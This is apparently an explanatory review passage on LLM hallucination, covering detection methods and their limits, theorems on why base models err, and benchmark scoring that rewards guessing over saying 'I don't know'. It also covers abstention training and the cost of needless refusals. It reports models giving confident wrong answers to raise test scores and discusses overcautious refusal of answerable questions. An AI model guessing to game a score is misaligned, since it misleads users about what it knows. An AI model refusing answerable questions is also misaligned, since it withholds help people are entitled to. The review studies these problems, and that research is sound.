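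One study tested 22 methods on Llama-3.3-70B and three of them on 11 other models, including two reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family. On HaluBench, SAPLMA and DRIFT did well across the models, while methods that needed no labels scored near chance. On RAGTruth, a set of answers based on retrieved documents, every method had an AUROC between 0.43 and 0.57.

These results may be too pessimistic about sampling methods. Both datasets date from 2024 and have fixed labels, so the tested models were probably processing answers written by other systems. Sampling measures the tested model's uncertainty, which may differ from that of the model that wrote the answer. RAGTruth also tests whether answers are faithful to a document, not whether they are true. The trained probes' failure on RAGTruth is still a reason for caution about using them on document-based answers.

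### Learning only from true statements

Methods that use labels get better results, which raises the question of whether labelled errors are necessary. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) studies this question mathematically. A detector starts with a possibly infinite list of candidate sets of statements. One of these sets, K, contains exactly the true statements, but the detector doesn't know which. It receives true statements one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, and every true statement eventually appears. It can also check whether a statement belongs to a given candidate set and whether the language model could produce it.

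After each example, the detector guesses whether the model hallucinates, which here means it can produce at least one statement outside K. The detector succeeds if its guesses are all correct from some point on.

A standard kind of example from learning theory shows why detecting hallucinations without outside evidence can be impossible. Suppose the statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and either all of them are true or only the first n are, for some unknown n. The model can produce every statement, so it hallucinates unless they are all true.

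Suppose an adversary repeatedly shows the detector statement 1. The detector must eventually guess that the model hallucinates, because statement 1 may be the only true one. The adversary then adds statement 2 and repeats it until the detector makes the same guess, then adds statement 3, and so on. If this continues forever, every statement appears, so all of them are true and the model never hallucinates. But the detector has guessed infinitely many times that it does. This argument applies to every detector, however much computing power it has.

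Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection from true statements alone is possible exactly when a learner could eventually identify K from the same examples. Each ability can be turned into the other:

- **From identification to detection:** Once the learner has settled on K, it checks more and more of the model's possible statements against K. If the model can produce a false one, the check eventually finds it.
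- **From detection to identification:** The learner treats each candidate set as if it were a model's output and asks the detector whether it hallucinates. True examples rule out candidates that lack a true statement, and the detector rules out those that contain a false one. The first candidate to survive both tests is K.

Earlier work had shown that few infinite collections of candidates allow identification, so the theorem is mostly a negative result. Fang and colleagues similarly found that no algorithm can learn to detect every kind of OOD input from in-distribution data alone.

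Labelled errors make detection possible. Suppose the detector sees every possible statement, each marked true or false. It only has to check whether the model could produce any of the statements marked false. If the model hallucinates, the detector eventually finds such a statement. If the model doesn't hallucinate, the detector never raises an alarm. This works for every list of candidates that can be numbered, including the one in the example.

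These theorems concern an idealised task in which the detector has unlimited time and never has to signal that it has finished. The verdict is about the model as a whole, so a user can't tell from it which answer to distrust. The positive result also assumes correct labels for every possible statement. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors would be enough in practice and what effect wrong labels would have. The theorems support using labelled errors, but they don't guarantee that a probe trained on 25,000 answers will judge the next answer correctly.

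### Which errors each signal can detect

The table shows what to expect from each signal for different kinds of error, assuming the probe was trained on labelled examples of similar text.

| Error | Repeated answers | Token or stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different wrong birthday each time | Detect it | Detects it if the confidence is low | Likely to detect it |
| The same wrong birthday each time, with low confidence | Miss it | Detects it | May detect it |
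| The same wrong birthday each time, with high confidence | Miss it | Misses it | May detect it |
| Real entities in a false relationship | Detect it if the answers vary | Detects it if the confidence is low | Often misses it if trained only on invented entities |

A probe may detect falsehoods that a model states consistently and confidently, because the probe's labels came from outside the model. In Phillips and colleagues' results for Qwen, the probe often gave a higher risk to wrong answers with zero entropy. But this works only if the activations for false statements differ from those for true ones. A model that learned a common misconception from thousands of web pages may process it just as it processes a well-known fact, and a probe trained on invented names would then have little to detect. An operator worried about such errors needs labelled examples of them to test the probe, or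 outside evidence to check the claims directly.

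## Training and scoring language models to say they do not know

Besides adding a detector to a language model that would otherwise guess, developers can try to train the model itself to say "I don't know" when it is likely to be wrong. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is difficult because the first stage of training makes some false statements statistically unavoidable, and the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing.

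### Generating is harder than judging

A language model is first pretrained, which means it learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. This produces a base model, which later training turns into a chatbot. Kalai and colleagues show that a base model can be expected to make false statements even if everything in its training text is true.

Their argument uses the model as a classifier. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. Half of the classifier's test examples come from the training distribution, so they are valid, and the other half are errors picked at random. The model assigns a probability to every statement, and the classifier labels a statement valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The theorem is:

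err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv ("is it valid") is the classifier's error rate. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives the statements above the cut-off and their total probability in the training distribution.

The factor of 2 arises in two ways, one for each kind of mistake the classifier can make:

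- **An error above the cut-off:** Each possible error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. The model generates this one with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much.
- **A valid statement below the cut-off:** These statements make up half as much of the test as of the training distribution. If δ is small, the model gives about as much total probability to everything below the cut-off as the training distribution does. At most |V|/|E| of that can go to valid statements, so the rest goes to errors.

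Suppose a model has never seen a certain person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. One date is valid and the other 364 are errors. No date has a probability above 1/364, so the classifier labels all of them invalid. It is right about every error and wrong about the true date, so its error rate is 50%, and δ is zero. The theorem therefore implies that the model errs at least 1 − 1/364 = 99.7% of the time. The actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

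### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing to estimate how often a model will encounter a fact that was not in its training data. The chance that the next example is new is roughly the share of examples so far that occurred exactly once. If ten mentions of birthdays include Einstein's five times, Marie Curie's three times and two other people's once each, the estimate is 20%.

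For facts that follow no pattern, this gives a second bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose fact appears only once, and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. Kalai and colleagues summarise the result as follows: if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This summary omits the correction terms, which matter unless the dataset is large. With s at 20%, 364 wrong dates and perfect calibration (δ = 0), the bound is 18.0% for 100 million examples but 7.7% for one million. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is barely above s, so the bound could not be much higher.

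The share s counts training examples, not people. Suppose a text mentions the birthdays of 800 famous people 100 times each and those of 200 others once each. The 200 are 20% of the people but only 0.25% of the mentions, so the bound is close to zero. The theorem's error rate gives famous people the same extra weight.

The bound helps explain why models rarely get capital cities wrong, since the training text repeats them many times. It doesn't explain invented references, because most publications appear in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that these errors may occur because the model itself is a poor fit for the task. They illustrate this kind of failure with an old type of language model that predicted each word using only the two words before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of", which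 doesn't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If the two openings are equally common, the model is wrong at least half the time.

The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues also lists out-of-distribution prompts among the causes of error. Its example is whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, a question that may be rare in the training text.

The theorem for arbitrary facts assumes that each fact can be written in only one way and that users' questions follow the same distribution as the training examples. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where these assumptions fail. They report that a follow-up study by Miao and Kearns largely confirms the relationship between one-off facts, calibration and hallucination.

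### Is hallucination inevitable?

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu et al., 2024) proves the theorem mentioned earlier by numbering all the computable models and defining a set of correct answers in which the answer to question n differs from model n's output. Every model is therefore wrong at least once, including one that always outputs "I don't know".

Kalai and colleagues reply that a system free of hallucinations is easy to build. It could use a database of questions and answers and a calculator to give, for example, the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and say "I don't know" to everything else.

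Their bound allows this because of the term δ. Suppose the training text states a person's birthday half the time and says "I don't know" the other half. A model that always says "I don't know" gives that reply a probability of 1 instead of 0.5, so δ is 0.5. The classifier's error rate is 25%, and doubling it and subtracting δ leaves a lower bound of zero on the model's error rate. Pretraining discourages such a model, because a large δ means that rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its training score. Later training has no such effect, so Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. As evidence, they show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning.

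Both results are correct, because Xu and colleagues count "I don't know" as an error and Kalai and colleagues don't. But the reply is weaker than it may appear, because the database avoids mistakes only because someone checked its contents in advance, while a chatbot that takes open questions has to judge its own reliability. Even a perfectly calibrated chatbot will sometimes be wrong if it answers whenever its confidence exceeds 90%.

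Other theorems cited in the 2025 paper show that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. Abstaining therefore lets a model avoid hallucination in principle, but it reduces coverage by an amount that has to be measured for each system.

### Why right-or-wrong tests reward guessing

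Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. "I don't know" then scores the same as a false answer, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". For example, a model that guesses a random date when asked for someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

Kalai and colleagues show the effect with two OpenAI models on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. They first asked the questions without saying how they would score the answers. Then they told the models to make their best guess because only correct answers would count.

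| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no rule stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, no rule stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

In the first comparison, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gave almost four times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini did better in the second. Its accuracy was lower in the first test because it abstained more often, not because it had less knowledge.

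In June 2025 Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks, including tests of science knowledge, mathematics and programming. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. A reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6, so a guess may still score higher than "I don't know". The sample is small, but it includes several benchmarks that OpenAI and Google report when they release a model.

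One of the nine, Humanity's Last Exam, also reports calibration error. Kalai and colleagues point out that calibration error doesn't measure hallucination. A model that answers every question wrongly with 0% confidence has no calibration error, while one that answers every question correctly with 0% confidence has the maximum.

### Stating the confidence target

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose writing their scoring rule into each question, with its penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a mistake and an instruction to answer only if the model's confidence is above t. The 2026 version of their paper corrects the penalty for t = 0.75 from 2 points to 3.

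The rule can also be written as a reward for abstaining. A right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one 0, and "I don't know" scores t. At t = 0.75, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model is more than 75% confident. Both forms lead to the same decisions because one score is a rescaled version of the other.

Some school exams subtract points for wrong answers and say so in the instructions. Kalai and colleagues argue that tests of language models should also state the penalty in the prompt. If the penalty is hidden, a model that often abstains can score higher under some penalties and a model that rarely abstains can score higher under others, and developers will disagree about which penalty is fair. If the penalty is stated, one model can do best at every penalty by adjusting how often it abstains, which they call behavioural calibration. An evaluator can test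 for it by counting right and wrong answers at several penalties, without asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage.

They also want the rule added to the main benchmarks, such as those for programming, rather than to separate hallucination tests. Otherwise, a developer who reduces hallucination may gain on one specialised test and lose on all the well-known ones.

### An experiment with four models

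The 2026 version tests how the scoring rule affects a developer's decision. It applies a simple consistency check to four models, in which the model answers a SimpleQA question twice and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The next table shows the results when the prompt stated no scoring rule. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the scores that the paper reports with and without a 1-point penalty.

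| Model | Right, no check | Wrong, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

For every model, the check removed more wrong answers than right ones but lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. For Gemini 3 Pro, it cut wrong answers by 19 percentage points and right answers by 10, so it is worth using if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half the credit for a right one.

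Without the check, stating a 1-point penalty in the prompt raised the models' scores by 3 to 20 points. The models also abstained more as the stated threshold rose, with one exception, but they still did not abstain enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so always answering "I don't know" would have scored higher.

With the rule in the prompt, the check improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. Abstaining is pointless at zero, so the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead, which raised accuracy by 1 or 2 points. This gain shows that a second answer can be useful when guessing is allowed, but not that abstaining improves accuracy.

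### Objections and uptake

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model could learn to abstain when a prompt mentions penalties and still guess when unsure in ordinary conversation. Tests that don't state a scoring rule are closer to normal use, and could measure whether a model treats an error about a lift's weight limit as worse than one about an acronym.

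Sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" also leaves out hedged answers, clarifying questions and replies that omit a doubtful detail, and it treats all errors as equally bad. Even with web search, a right-or-wrong test rewards guessing when the search finds nothing.

Some evaluators have begun to penalise errors. Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score" that gives 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so answering raises a model's expected score only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues prefer this to accuracy but would state the scoring rule in the prompt. Voss wrote in November 2026 that grading models on their refusals as well as their answers was not yet standard practice in the industry.

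### Three ways to calculate a hallucination rate

Evaluators who count errors divide them by different totals. Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions. Model A gets 600 right and 100 wrong, and abstains on 300. Model B gets 700 right and 270 wrong, and abstains on 30.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 70% |
| Errors as a share of all questions | 10% | 27% |
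| Errors as a share of answers given | 14% | 28% |
| Errors as a share of questions not answered correctly | 25% | 90% |

Model A has the lower error rate on all three measures, but if one model is reported to "hallucinate 25% of the time" and another 27%, the first figure might be A's rate on the last measure and the second B's rate on the first. The choice between the models also depends on how heavily errors are penalised. If a wrong answer loses L points, A scores 600 − 100L and B scores 700 − 270L, so A is better when L is above about 0.59.

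The second measure is selective risk, which a user can use to judge how far to trust an answer. The last measure is how often a model guesses wrongly when it fails to give the right answer, and it can get worse as a model improves. If model A learned the answers to 200 of the questions it used to decline, it would have 800 right answers, 100 wrong answers and 100 abstentions. It would make the same number of errors as before, but the last measure would rise from 25% to 50%.

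### AA-Omniscience

The last measure is the one behind many recent headlines. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including law, health and software engineering. Their company, Artificial Analysis, compares AI models and publishes the results. The main result is a net score from −100 to 100, in which right answers add points, wrong answers subtract them and refusals do neither. A score of 0 means as many right answers as wrong ones. The "hallucination rate" is a separate figure:

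hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it than on the original. Some questions are private, to guard against models that have trained on the public ones. Across 86 models, scores on public and private questions were almost the same.

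In the latest standings, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on its "Max" setting has the highest net score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is next at 8%.

The hallucination rate of the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, must be much higher. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model got about 12% of all questions wrong. That is 13% of its right and wrong answers combined, but about 57% of the 21% of questions it failed to answer correctly. It answers far more questions correctly than most models, and it usually guesses when it lacks the correct answer.

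A small model can reach a low hallucination rate by declining almost everything. In an earlier version of its standings, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B first, with a rate of 1%. Kalai and colleagues note that a small model can sometimes identify its limits more easily. A model with no Māori can decline a question in that language, while a model with some Māori has to estimate its confidence in an answer. Such caution is real, but a model that answers few questions has limited use.

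Voss reported in November 2026 that Gemini 4 Carbon, then unreleased, "hallucinates 4.2% of the time". The 4.2% is a share of the questions that the model didn't answer correctly, not of all questions. Voss adds that this was the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of questions correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon therefore didn't give a correct answer to at most 55% of questions, and its wrong answers came to at most 2.3% of all questions, so the headline overstated how often it made false statements. In the same article, Voss wrote that Grok 4.2 hallucinated on roughly 22% of questions. This appears to be the same mistake, since Artificial Analysis gave 22% as the hallucination rate of one version of that model.

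Scores have risen quickly. When the test appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the leading models scored only slightly above 0, with Claude models lowest on hallucination and Grok 4 highest on accuracy. Soon afterwards, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that the new leader scored 13 points and that only four of 40 models had a positive score. The current score is 67 points, on a harder set of questions. However, a net score corresponds to a threshold of 50%, so it is weak evidence of whether a model would abstain enough for a use in which errors do much more harm.

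### The same question every day

AA-Omniscience uses specialised questions and gives each answer a single verdict. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same ordinary questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. They then assessed by hand the repeated answers to 22 questions, on subjects from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

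Many of the answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive questions. When chatbots failed, they were mostly overconfident. They sometimes presented outdated information as current, or gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. In a few cases they were clearly inconsistent, and one model abandoned a coherent answer.

Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* defines consistency as giving materially the same answer over time and when a user rewords the question. Measuring semantic entropy by repeating a question on one day would miss an answer that changes the next day. An outdated answer can also be consistent, so Full Fact separately judges whether a chatbot recognises that its knowledge may be out of date. The study has only 22 questions, so it is better evidence of what kinds of failure occur than of how common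 they are.

Confident but incomplete answers don't fit a simple choice between answering and abstaining. A chatbot asked about a rule that differs between England and Scotland should name both rules or ask where the user lives, rather than say "I don't know".

### Rewards for honest confidence

Reinforcement learning often uses the same right-or-wrong scoring as the benchmarks. The model tries a question, gets 1 point if it is right and 0 if not, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned points. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead have the model state a confidence q along with its answer, and use the reward

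c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% earns 0.36 points on average, and claiming 100% earns 0.20. In general the best q is the true probability p, which earns p² on average. This also rewards the model for choosing the answer most likely to be right, since p² rises with p. Giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn nothing.

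This training greatly improved calibration without reducing accuracy, including on tasks unlike those used in training. Ordinary right-or-wrong rewards made calibration worse. The method supplies a confidence that an operator can compare with a threshold suited to the task, but it doesn't make the model abstain.

*TruthRL* (2025) trains a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a false answer. Training compares several attempts at the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a question it can't answer, of which six are wrong and two are "I don't know". If false answers and abstentions both score −1, all eight attempts score the same and the model learns nothing from them. With the three-way reward, the average is −0.75, so training reinforces the two abstentions. Across four sets of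 questions, TruthRL reduced hallucinations by 28.9% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning.

This kind of reward trains the model to use a single confidence threshold. Guessing earns more than abstaining when the chance of being right is above 50%, a threshold that may suit a trivia game but is too low for a pharmacy. The stated confidence targets that Kalai and colleagues propose would avoid fixing one threshold if developers also trained with them and varied the penalty for wrong answers from prompt to prompt.

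### Questions that have no answer

A model may also need to abstain because of a flaw in the question. For example, "A train travels for two hours. How far does it go?" cannot be answered without the train's speed. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include questions with missing details, false premises or no known answer. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Further training for reasoning made models 24% worse at abstaining on average, even in mathematics and science, which such training emphasises. A carefully worded system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) improved abstention.

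These results fit the argument about incentives, because training for reasoning usually rewards correct final answers and the training problems nearly always have a correct answer. They don't prove that this reward is the cause. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

### The cost of needless refusals

A model that declined every question would score perfectly on a test with only unanswerable questions. Refusing loses a correct answer whenever the model would have been right, and a higher threshold loses more of these answers. The next table uses the earlier example of a calibrated system that knows the answers to 770 of 1,000 questions.

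| Threshold | Wrong answers given | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 160 | 30 |
| 0.75 | 80 | 150 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 390 |

Raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.9 prevents 60 errors but withholds another 240 right answers. This is worthwhile only if an error does more than four times as much harm as a right answer does good.

Refusals seem less harmful in the SimpleQA test of GPT-5-mini. When the researchers told the model to guess, the share of right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by 55.9. Only about 9% of the extra answers were right, so abstaining on those questions made sense at any confidence threshold above that.

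Voss cites an October 2026 study by First Page Sage in which AI platforms that declined more questions also hallucinated less. This is partly because a declined question can't produce a false answer, and the finding doesn't show how many of the refusals were needless. An evaluator can estimate that number by asking the declined questions again with an instruction to guess, then counting the right answers.
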